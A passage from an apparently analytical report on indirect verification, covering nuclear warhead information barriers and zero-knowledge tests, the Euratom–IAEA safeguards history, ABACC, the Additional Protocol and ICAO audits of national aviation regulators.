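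If a treaty required states to destroy warheads, a state could cheat in a different way, by offering a dummy for destruction and keeping the real weapon. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) identifies this as a possibility that inspectors must rule out. They would therefore need proof that an object is a warhead, which covers and a simple neutron detector cannot provide.

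### The electronic barrier

An electronic information barrier makes the revealing measurement but keeps the data inside a sealed machine. A typical inspection would go as follows:

1. The host brings the item in a closed container, so that the inspectors cannot see its shape.
2. A detector inside a shielded box measures the radiation.
3. The signal goes to a processor in the same box, which has no connection to the outside.
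4. The processor checks the measurement against criteria that both sides agreed beforehand.
5. A green light comes on if the item passes, and a red one if it fails.
6. The machine erases the measurement.

The inspectors see only the machine's indicator light. They verify directly, since they are present and choose what to test, but they depend on the machine to examine the warhead. The method is useful only if the criteria are good and the machine reports the result accurately.

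### Attribute tests and template tests

There are two main kinds of criteria. An attribute test checks whether an item has agreed properties, such as containing plutonium. A template test checks whether it matches another item that the inspectors already accept as a real warhead.

The best-known attribute test comes from the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the IAEA pursued from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to be able to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its classified shape or composition. They settled on three attributes:

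- plutonium is present
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low, as it is in plutonium made for weapons
- the mass of plutonium is above a minimum.

Russian and American laboratories built a machine for these tests and demonstrated it in the Russian nuclear city of Sarov in 2009. It used thresholds of 0.1 for the ratio and 2 kilograms for the mass. By then the initiative had ended without placing any weapon plutonium under the planned inspections.

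An attribute test needs no reference warhead, which is a great practical advantage. But the host can also work out from the test exactly how to cheat, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is 2, the host can remove almost half and still pass. It could even present a lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon. Tighter thresholds would make this harder, but they would have to describe real warheads more closely and so might be secret themselves, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) observes.

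Template tests are harder to cheat in this way. The machine records a detailed fingerprint of a reference warhead and compares later items with it, so it can detect missing plutonium or a different type of warhead. Nobody has to publish the fingerprint. However, each type of warhead needs its own reference, and the method works only if that reference is a real warhead, because dummies would match a dummy reference.

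Inspectors could take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile among those the host has deployed. A state is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on to deter an attack, especially if it does not know which missile the inspectors will pick. The inspectors would then have to keep the warhead under seal and surveillance so that nobody could swap it.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubted that this would be easy. They noted in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that if the reference were an empty container, a state could declare any number of identical empty containers and pass every test. This danger seems greater for weapons in storage than for deployed ones, since there is less evidence that a warhead is real if it has never been on a missile.

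### Who handled the equipment last

If the inspectors bring their own machine, the host will worry that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host supplies the machine instead, the inspectors will worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green. The host therefore has to certify that the machine will not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to authenticate it, which means checking that its answers are true.

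An inspector who opens the machine to authenticate it could alter it, so the host will want to certify it again. That gives the host a chance to alter it too, which would undo the authentication. A machine that has measured a warhead may still contain secret data, so the host will probably not let the inspectors take the machine home. It usually stays in the host's country between inspections, where the host has plenty of time to tamper with it.

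Modern electronics make this much worse. According to Kowitt and colleagues, the integrated circuits in such a machine may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Nobody can inspect all of them for an extra function.

One remedy is to make several copies of the equipment and choose between them at random. The inspectors might supply ten, and the host would take eight apart and leave two for the inspection. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that altered equipment goes unnoticed at 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or 1 in 45 for ten. This is the chance that both remaining copies are altered if the inspectors altered exactly two, but a spy may need only one. A single altered copy would be among the last two with probability 2/n, or 1 in 5 for ten copies, so a cautious host would want more than ten.

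Random choice can protect the inspectors in the same way. They can pick one machine for the inspection at the last moment, then take home another that has never been near a warhead and dismantle it. The host would have to alter most of the machines to be confident of cheating, and would then probably be caught.

The two sides can also design and build the machine together, so that each understands every part. This is a good way to remove disagreements about what the machine should do, but it does not prevent tampering once one side is alone with it. Seals, cameras and shared storage can reduce that risk, though the seals and cameras also need checking.

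A third remedy is to use electronics simple enough to inspect. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser proposed using a 1970s processor of the kind found in early Apple computers. Its parts are large by today's standards, and its makers had no reason to rig it for a warhead inspection decades later. The two sides would still have to check the software it runs.

Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no software or digital chips. It consists of about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, which either side can X-ray or test on a bench. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

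The circuit selects neutrons by their arrival time. A generator sends a short pulse of neutrons through the object to a detector 2 metres away, and faster neutrons arrive first. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts the neutrons in this window and in another, from 95 to 105 microseconds, when uranium absorbs few. It blocks everything else. The ratio of the two counts shows whether there is as much uranium-235 in the beam as in the reference. A second uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in front of the object so that the inspectors cannot work out the object's composition from the ratio.

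In the test, a highly enriched uranium foil gave a ratio of 0.372 and a depleted uranium plate gave 0.482. The difference was six times the combined measurement error. Two measurements of the enriched foil, taken on different days, agreed closely.

This result is impressive for such simple electronics, but the team used flat pieces of uranium rather than anything shaped like a warhead. The team had no plutonium, and did not test whether the machine would detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The main result uses data from only two days because the neutron generator was too unstable on the others. The host and the inspectors would also have to check the detector, the cables and the power supply, because someone could still hide something in them.

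### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began to study these problems together in 2007. No country without nuclear weapons had worked so closely with a nuclear power before on verifying the dismantling of warheads. In their first large exercise, they swapped roles to avoid risking real secrets. Norway played "Torland", a fictional nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons and sent inspectors.

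The British team made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and inspected the dismantling in June 2009. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Inspectors followed it through the facility with seals, cameras and radiation monitors, under managed access rules. The two countries had built a prototype barrier with a gamma-ray detector and a light that showed whether cobalt was present. In December 2010, Norwegians acted as the inspectors in another exercise in Britain, which focused more on the security rules of a real weapons site. The two countries later developed the barrier further to detect weapon-grade plutonium.

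The two governments reported to the NPT review conference in 2010 that a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections without learning how to make one. Managed access also worked reasonably well. But the host's safety and security rules sometimes kept inspectors from doing what they wanted, and every gap in their observation made it harder to be sure that nobody had swapped the bomb. The governments had not fully solved the problem of authentication.

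The exercises are better evidence about procedures than about resistance to cheating. The participants were allies who wanted the inspections to succeed. Inspectors who disliked a restriction could discuss it with people they would work with again, whereas a real host might use the same restriction to hide something. Using cobalt in place of plutonium also made detection easier, because cobalt emits strong, easily recognised gamma rays.

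### A measurement that never records the secret

An electronic barrier measures secret information and then hides it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a template test that never records the secret in a readable form. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

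The method uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet may turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the tube keeps a running count of the neutrons it records without needing electronics.

Suppose a true warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles in a detector. The host knows this number but wants to keep it secret. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detector to neutrons until 4,600 bubbles form. The beam through the warhead then adds about 400, for a total of about 5,000. Both sides agreed on 5,000 in advance, so the inspectors learn nothing new when they count the bubbles.

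If the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons to produce 800 bubbles, the total will be about 5,400. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of 5,000, or 71. The total is therefore more than five standard deviations above the expected 5,000, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

The host might try to hide the fake by preparing a detector with only 4,200 bubbles. To prevent this, the inspectors test the reference warhead too and decide at the last moment which detector goes with which object. The possible totals are:

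| Bubbles before the test | Real warhead adds 400 | Fake adds 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| 4,200 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

A host with one real reference and one fake could prepare a detector to suit each. It would have a 50 per cent chance of the inspectors matching them as it hoped. The chance of this happening in all five of five rounds, with new detectors each time, would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If the host instead prepares both detectors with the same number of bubbles, one of the items fails (the reference at 4,200 bubbles, the fake at 4,600).

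The random variation between tests must not reveal anything either. A warhead that adds 400 bubbles on average might add 385 in one test and 420 in another, and the size of this variation depends on the secret average. The host therefore makes the starting number vary in the same random way, so that the total varies as inspectors would expect from an average of 5,000, whatever the warhead's design.

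A real test would use many detectors and view the warhead from several angles. In an earlier computer simulation, described in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013) replaced the 7.75 kilograms of tungsten in a test object's rings with lead. They made the test strict enough to wrongly reject 5 per cent of genuine items, which inspectors would then retest. With an agreed total of only 1,000 bubbles per detector, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the lead more than 99 per cent of the time.

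### The laboratory test

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method with real detectors at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four that differed. Each test combined ten exposures, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

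| Arrangement under the hood | Chance that a genuine item would look at least this wrong |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47 per cent |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added or removed | At most about 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The detectors easily caught the first three fakes. The last was borderline. Inspectors would reject it if they allowed 5 per cent of genuine items to fail, but accept it if they allowed only 1 per cent. More bubbles or repeated tests would make such a fake easier to detect. When the item was genuine, the counts varied about as much as expected by chance, which is necessary for keeping the design secret.

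The experiment used no nuclear material and tested the objects in only one position, with one kind of neutron beam. It therefore did not test for an important form of cheating, which is replacing weapon-grade uranium with ordinary uranium. The fast neutrons it used do not distinguish the two well, so a real inspection would also need slower ones. Kowitt's experiment addressed the type of uranium but not the shape of the object. Nobody appears to have tested for both on a realistic warhead.

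Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds when a host presents many fakes at once. Let n be the number of items, including one real reference, and let β be the chance that the test overlooks a mismatch. If the inspectors assign the detectors at random, the host escapes with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

The first part is the chance that the one detector set prepared for the reference ends up on the reference, so that everything matches. The second is the chance that it ends up on another item and the test misses the mismatch. With ten items and a β of 0.1, the total is 0.19. Philippe and colleagues think this may be low enough to deter cheating. A host whose only goal was to save a large secret arsenal might accept those odds, but a second independent round would reduce the chance of escaping detection to about 4 per cent.

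### When the test goes wrong

The method protects an honest host only if everything works. Marleau and colleagues showed how information could leak otherwise. If the warhead is slightly off centre, some detectors record too many neutrons and others too few, in a pattern that traces the edges of its parts. If the neutron beam fails to switch on, the inspectors see the starting numbers, which are effectively a negative image of the warhead. Even tiny errors might add up over many inspections.

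The same weakness makes it hard to prove that the equipment works. Inspectors would like to see it reject a fake, but a rejection reveals part of the secret. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors learn that some counts are wrong but not which positions they came from. They are less sure that revealing the size of the errors would be harmless.

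Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, offer another solution. A camera photographs the detectors, but nobody develops the film yet. The host checks the detectors privately for leaks and, if it finds none, gives them to the inspectors, who compare them with the developed photographs. This stops the host from altering the result, but the host could still claim that an unwelcome result is too sensitive to release, so the treaty would have to limit how often a host may do that.

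Physicists at MIT have proposed a rival method, which sends high-energy photons through the warhead and then through a foil of secret composition. It is also a template test, so a host can defeat it with a false reference. It is therefore an overstatement to call the method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", as R. Scott Kemp did when they published it in 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

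### Chinese research on machine learning

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have tried to do without the reference warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors cannot be sure a template is genuine, that it may leak secrets, and that it works for only one design. They replace the template with a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to classify measurements.

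In this design, a neutron source makes the uranium in the warhead release more neutrons, which pass through a polyethylene plate with 400 holes. The host fills 60 per cent of the holes with rods, in a random pattern that it keeps secret. The plate scatters the neutrons before they reach an array of bubble detectors. Without the plate, the readings clearly show a round object, but the plate hides its shape.

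The researchers simulated readings from real and fake warheads with many different plates, and trained the network to tell the real warheads from the fakes. One fake had uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96, and another was missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium. They report that the network can recognise real warheads of several designs.

The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. The researchers regard this as proof that it does not learn the weapon's design. But a state could then hand over loose uranium and keep its warhead. The network is in effect an attribute test for enough highly enriched uranium, and such tests have always had this weakness. That may be acceptable for a treaty meant to reduce the amount of weapon material, but not for one meant to reduce the number of weapons.

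All the results come from simulations. The paper gives no error rate and does not test whether inspectors could recover the shape by averaging many readings to cancel out the effect of the plates. The network also brings back some of the problems that bubble detectors were supposed to remove. Both sides would have to trust the computer that runs the network and make sure nobody had trained the network to accept a particular kind of fake. The researchers propose that host and inspectors train it together, but this helps only if they can also protect it afterwards.

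The work is still politically interesting because Chinese weapons scientists are studying the same technical problem as American and British ones, even though no arms control treaty requires China to let anyone inspect its warheads. It is not evidence that the Chinese government would accept inspections.

### Warheads that nobody declares

Even a perfect barrier can only test the warheads a state declares, so it cannot show whether the state has others. Glaser and Goldston call this question "also (very) important, but not discussed here".

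*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to make declarations more useful without publishing where every warhead is. A state would give the other side a short digital fingerprint of each record in its warhead list. It could later prove that the records obey the treaty, or reveal a few of them to inspectors, but could not secretly change earlier records. The researchers have built a prototype and simulated how two countries would use it. A warhead that matched none of the records would be strong evidence of cheating, but inspectors would have to find it themselves, because the proofs would still work if the state left warheads off its list.

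Inspectors can also look for hidden warheads by comparing past production with present stocks, as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium, but a good barrier can make this harder. Inspectors who see only a green light do not know how much plutonium the warhead contains, so they cannot add it to the accounts. One solution is to wait until the host has dismantled many warheads, and then weigh their plutonium together. If the host mixed several types, it could give inspectors a total without revealing how much plutonium went into any one design, though errors in old production records would remain.

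## Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

West European governments protected their civil nuclear industry by keeping their own inspectorate between the plants and the IAEA. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) began work in 1958 with six members: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Its inspectors could enter civil nuclear plants in all six countries. Euratom is the main example in arms control of an intermediary that carries out inspections itself. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, describes Euratom's right of "self-inspection" as a burden on the IAEA for many years.

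### The dispute over self-inspection

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, they had to decide who would inspect countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to do it, above all in West Germany. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some IAEA inspectors could be Soviet citizens. Bunn, one of the American negotiators who had to resolve the deadlock, recalls it in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006).

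Some governments also feared that inspections would allow industrial espionage. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, attributes this argument mainly to Japan and West Germany. The nuclear powers would be exempt from inspection, so their companies could compete without the same risk. With the European Commission's support, Euratom's non-nuclear members demanded that the IAEA treat Euratom's checks as equal to its own and not carry out its own inspections in their countries.

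In 1967 President Johnson and Prime Minister Wilson responded by offering to open American and British civil plants to the IAEA. The Soviet Union refused to do the same. Goldschmidt, who was chairing the IAEA's board when he wrote, thought the offer was mostly psychological, because each government would decide which plants to leave out. He compared it to a traveller choosing which suitcases customs officers may open.

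West Germany may have had a further motive. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin 1967), an American briefing paper, traced all the country's objections to a reluctance to give up nuclear weapons for good without progress towards reunification. This was an ally's guess about private motives, but Bunn mentions similar doubts in Italy. Some of the resistance to inspectors was therefore probably resistance to the treaty itself. The fear of espionage also seems to have been real. In February 1967 a West German official told colleagues that if they could not avoid inspections, they should press for automatic instruments at key points instead of people, as a government worried about what inspectors might notice would do.

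Timerbaev (1999), who negotiated for the Soviet side, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the Soviet Union called Euratom's checks "self-monitoring". American officials shared some of this concern. William Foster, the head of the American delegation, wrote to President Johnson that the Soviets would not accept "the inspection of our allies by our allies". Secretary of State Dean Rusk said he did not doubt Euratom, but had to convince 120 other countries, which might form "families" of their own and refuse outside inspectors. Sweden and Egypt wanted the same rules for everyone. Japan, which feared espionage as much as West Germany did, also opposed self-monitoring. It had no regional inspectorate, so an exemption for Euratom would have left it worse off than its European competitors.

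The word "self-inspection" was a little unfair, because Euratom's inspectors worked for the Community and national governments could not give them orders. According to an official history by the U.S. Department of State, Foster reminded the Soviets that Euratom owned all the civil nuclear material in its member countries. National officials could not inspect four of its facilities without Euratom's consent.

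But all of Euratom's six members belonged to NATO, and an inspectorate that answers to a country's allies may be slow to embarrass it. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate and never delivered it. Most accounts say the cargo went to Israel. Euratom discovered the loss, but the public did not hear of it until 1977. The case shows how an intermediary can keep a failure secret, though IAEA inspectors might not have prevented the loss, because full IAEA safeguards begin only at a later stage of processing.

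### The compromise in Article III

The first American draft of the NPT, in August 1965, asked countries to cooperate with IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". The next draft, in 1966, left inspections out. Meanwhile, the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside auditors. Euratom would do most of the inspection work, and the IAEA would check periodically that Euratom did it well.

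A later draft gave Euratom and the IAEA three years to agree on how this would work. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically, a provision negotiators called the "guillotine". In April 1967 West Germany proposed a replacement without the automatic step, and the United States accepted it. The change would have let Euratom's members put off IAEA inspections indefinitely, unless the treaty set some other penalty for delay.

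Bunn and Timerbaev found a solution during a trip into the mountains above Lake Geneva. Timerbaev suggested that states could conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to change its position, so each told its own government that the draft came from the other side.

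The Soviet ambassador formally proposed a version on 1 September 1967. West Germany complained that it did not mention verifying other safeguards systems, and Italy objected that it did not recognise Euratom and the IAEA as equals. In January 1968, after further changes, the two superpowers presented the text that became Article III. It obliged non-nuclear states to start negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring an agreement into force within 18 months of starting negotiations.

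Article III gave the IAEA the final responsibility, and Timerbaev quotes a French journalist who thought the Soviet Union had won. But Euratom's non-nuclear members, which signed the treaty in 1968 or 1969, delayed ratification until they had negotiated inspection rules they liked. Bunn says the delay gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position. They ratified in 1975, according to a history published by the IAEA. The provers had considerable influence over the details because they could wait, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them in the treaty.

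### Who counts and who checks

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms for inspections under the NPT. Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material. The IAEA verifies these accounts and must make "independent measurements and observations" as part of that work. It also considers how well the state's accounting system works, including how independent the system is from the companies that run the plants, so a state with a good regulator can expect fewer inspections.

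INFCIRC/153 also protects the state:

- routine inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points", where they can measure material or watch its movement
- they usually give notice of a day or a week, although some inspections can be unannounced
- the state can object to individual inspectors and send its own officials along
- the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and may have to read sensitive plant designs on the state's premises.

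Inspection time is also limited. For a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly allowance is 30√E person-days, with a minimum of 450, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of enriched uranium counts as the square of its enrichment. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium therefore has an allowance of 600 person-days a year, and a plant with four times as much plutonium has only twice that allowance.

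The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of* (1973), known as INFCIRC/193, applies these terms to Euratom, which takes over most of the state's duties. A protocol to the agreement divides the work as follows:

| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects the operators' reports and keeps central accounts | Receives monthly reports of changes, and lists of stock after each stocktaking |
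| Plant designs | Collects the information | Examines it together with Euratom |
| Inspections | Plans and carries them out | Attends some of them, mainly as an observer |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly selected batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches at the same time |
| Results | Sends its working papers for inspections the IAEA attended, and reports on the others | Draws its own conclusion |

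IAEA inspectors could do more than observe only if the IAEA and Euratom had agreed on it beforehand, or if it was essential, urgent and unforeseeable. The agreed estimates of inspection effort were also a maximum, as long as Euratom did its share. If the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, its Board of Governors could still report this to the UN Security Council.

Euratom hid little about the nuclear material from the IAEA, which received the accounts and could measure samples. It mainly reduced how often foreign inspectors entered the plants and how freely they worked there. The IAEA also had to keep its findings confidential from other governments. Euratom's members protected more of their secrets through these limits on access and disclosure than by withholding figures.

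INFCIRC/153 and INFCIRC/193 both let a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, so this gap exists with or without an intermediary. The IAEA must agree to the timing and reporting, but has no right to classified knowledge of the activity. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, began talks with the IAEA on such an arrangement in 2022.

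### What independent measurement adds

The IAEA does not have to repeat all of Euratom's work to detect false accounts. Suppose that a store holds 200 containers and that someone has removed material from ten of them. Euratom has missed this, or has chosen to ignore it. The IAEA measures 40 containers chosen at random, and its instruments always recognise a tampered one. The chance that all ten escape the sample is

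(160/200) × (159/199) × … × (151/191) ≈ 0.10.

The IAEA therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered container while measuring only a fifth of the total. If only one container had been tampered with, the IAEA would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it with the same 40 measurements.

This protection depends on random selection and on the IAEA making the measurements, or at least controlling the instruments. Under the protocol, the two inspectorates agree in advance on how to select samples, and the IAEA receives material to analyse in its own laboratory. An observer who only watches Euratom's staff read their instruments learns less, because the instruments could be wrong.

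Measurement error still limits what the IAEA can be sure of, as it did in South Africa. At a plant that handles 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 20 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms might be enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help to compensate, since they can show whether anyone moved the material.

### The 1992 partnership

For years Euratom added to the IAEA's work, although an intermediary should reduce the verifier's work. *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* cites a 1991 joint review, which found that IAEA activities in the European Community were "vastly in excess" of those elsewhere. The two inspectorates duplicated each other's work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis, and Euratom probably took at least as many. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, estimate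 that about half the total would have been enough.

In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Under its main rule, "one job, one person", one inspector did a task and both organisations used the result, with quality checks. At an ordinary power reactor, an inspector from either side could carry out the quarterly visits between yearly stocktakings. Euratom's staff could install and remove cameras in sealed units fitted with devices that recorded where they had been. The two inspectorates reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

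An earlier ODI case study dates the joint teams from 1992, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both IAEA officials, say the 1992 agreement replaced those teams.

| IAEA inspection effort | Before the partnership | Under the partnership |
|---|---|---|
| A German plant making low-enriched fuel | 450 person-days a year | 65 |
| A plant making fuel from plutonium and uranium | about 650 | 330 |
| All the Euratom states under INFCIRC/193 | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

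These figures exaggerate the effect of the partnership because two large facilities had closed and the second plant in the table was not fully operating. The savings still allowed the IAEA to move inspectors to other work, including in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told its board in June 1992 that delegating safeguards to Euratom would be unacceptable, and that the IAEA had to have all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. But "one job, one person" makes the IAEA more dependent on Euratom than it would be if two people did the same job. If a Euratom inspector makes the only visit in a quarter, the IAEA has to rely on that inspector's work and on seals and cameras that both sides use. The arrangement is sensible where Euratom is competent and has little reason to lie. It would be riskier with an intermediary controlled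 by one government.

### Rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil built a different kind of regional inspectorate. Both had developed uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards while under military rule. In 1991 their civilian governments created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Later that year they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in both countries. It entered into force in 1994.

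ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from Brazil and Argentina. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. As in Europe, the IAEA coordinates its inspections with the regional body but must reach its own conclusions.

The self-inspection objection has less force against ABACC, because inspectors in each country come from the other, which would be in danger if its neighbour built a bomb. Euratom's inspectors come from many countries, but they work for an organisation of allies. Argentina and Brazil are now partners too, though, and each appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. ABACC is good evidence that former rivals can reassure each other through mutual inspection, but weaker evidence that outsiders should trust them without IAEA checks.

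In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors could see at the Resende enrichment plant. Brazil had put screens around its centrifuges to protect their design, and the IAEA feared that the screens would also hide a way of diverting uranium. Under a compromise, inspectors could see more of the pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered. Although ABACC already acted as an intermediary between the plant and the IAEA, the IAEA still wanted to see some of the equipment for itself, and Brazil still needed an information barrier to protect the design.

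### The Additional Protocol

Counting declared material does not reveal a secret programme, as the IAEA learned in Iraq, but measurements can sometimes give a clue. In 1992 IAEA inspectors in North Korea wiped surfaces inside sealed laboratory boxes and analysed the particles. The results did not match what North Korea had declared, according to the Acronym Institute. American satellite pictures also showed that a two-storey building had apparently become a one-storey one.

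INFCIRC/153 allows "special inspections" when ordinary information is inadequate, but the IAEA must consult the state and get its agreement for access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can call on the state to act without delay. Independent measurements had exposed a false declaration by North Korea, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspect sites there that might have explained it. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the NPT.

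In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. It widens the information that states supply and the places inspectors can go. A state must declare uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can take environmental samples and ask to take them at places the state has not declared. The state may use managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others make weapons.

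The European Union negotiated three versions of the Additional Protocol: one for its then 13 members without nuclear weapons, one for France and one for the United Kingdom (CORDIS, *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards*). The version for members without nuclear weapons, Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), has seven articles on the IAEA's wider access and entered into force in 2004. Euratom reports to the IAEA on nuclear material, but governments are responsible for declaring activities outside Euratom's usual work, such as making centrifuge parts. The IAEA therefore deals more directly with states when it looks for hidden programmes.

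The Protocol also lets the IAEA eventually conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, whereas without one it can say only that it found no diversion of declared material. In its safeguards statement for 2024, published in 2025, the IAEA drew this broader conclusion for roughly 75 states. More than 140 states had a Protocol in force by then, but the IAEA needs time to assess each state and must first resolve any sign of undeclared activity.

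### States that refuse the Protocol

The Protocol is voluntary, and some states with important nuclear programmes have stayed out. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to its NPT obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also want to protect the country's enrichment and submarine technology, and argue that ABACC already provides assurance. Argentina has objected less strongly but has been reluctant to act without Brazil. Neither country had signed by the end of 2025. Egypt objects to taking on further duties while Israel remains outside the NPT.

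West Germany and Japan made the same complaint about unequal burdens in the 1960s. It is partly fair, since the nuclear powers still choose which of their civil plants to open to inspection. But it does not show whether a state has a hidden programme.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, agreed that a regional arrangement such as ABACC could meet the group's conditions for buying enrichment technology until a state adopted the Protocol. This convenient compromise with Argentina and Brazil treated ABACC and the Protocol as closer substitutes than they are. ABACC inspectors may understand their neighbour's industry very well, but they mainly check declared material, while the Protocol is meant to help the IAEA find what a state has not declared.

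Iran has used the Protocol as a bargaining tool. It applied the Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and stopped when the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. It resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, then stopped again in February 2021 under a law that demanded relief from American sanctions. The IAEA could still visit declared enrichment plants, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, which made it much harder to rule out a hidden plant.

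In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards agreement because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the level for weapons. Iran had declared this stock and the IAEA had measured it regularly until the war, but in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify it since.

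## Audits of national regulators in aviation, shipping and finance

In civil aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies leave direct inspection to national regulators and examine only how well the regulators do it. In nuclear verification, by contrast, the IAEA's inspectors remeasure some of the uranium that Euratom's inspectors have already measured. Auditing regulators is the most indirect form of verification in regular use, and nearly every state accepts it. It is also the model for the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed.

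### How ICAO audits an aviation regulator

The Chicago Convention of 1944 makes each state responsible for the airlines it licenses and the aircraft on its register. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and since 1999 has audited how well states enforce them. Its auditors may visit an airline or an airport to judge the regulator's work.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes the procedure. ICAO chooses which states to audit by looking at their earlier results, the amount of air traffic and their progress in fixing known problems. The auditors then work through a list of 790 questions on matters such as aviation law, inspectors' training and the investigation of accidents. They mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable,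 and a state that can't produce enough evidence fails the question. The score is

effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100.

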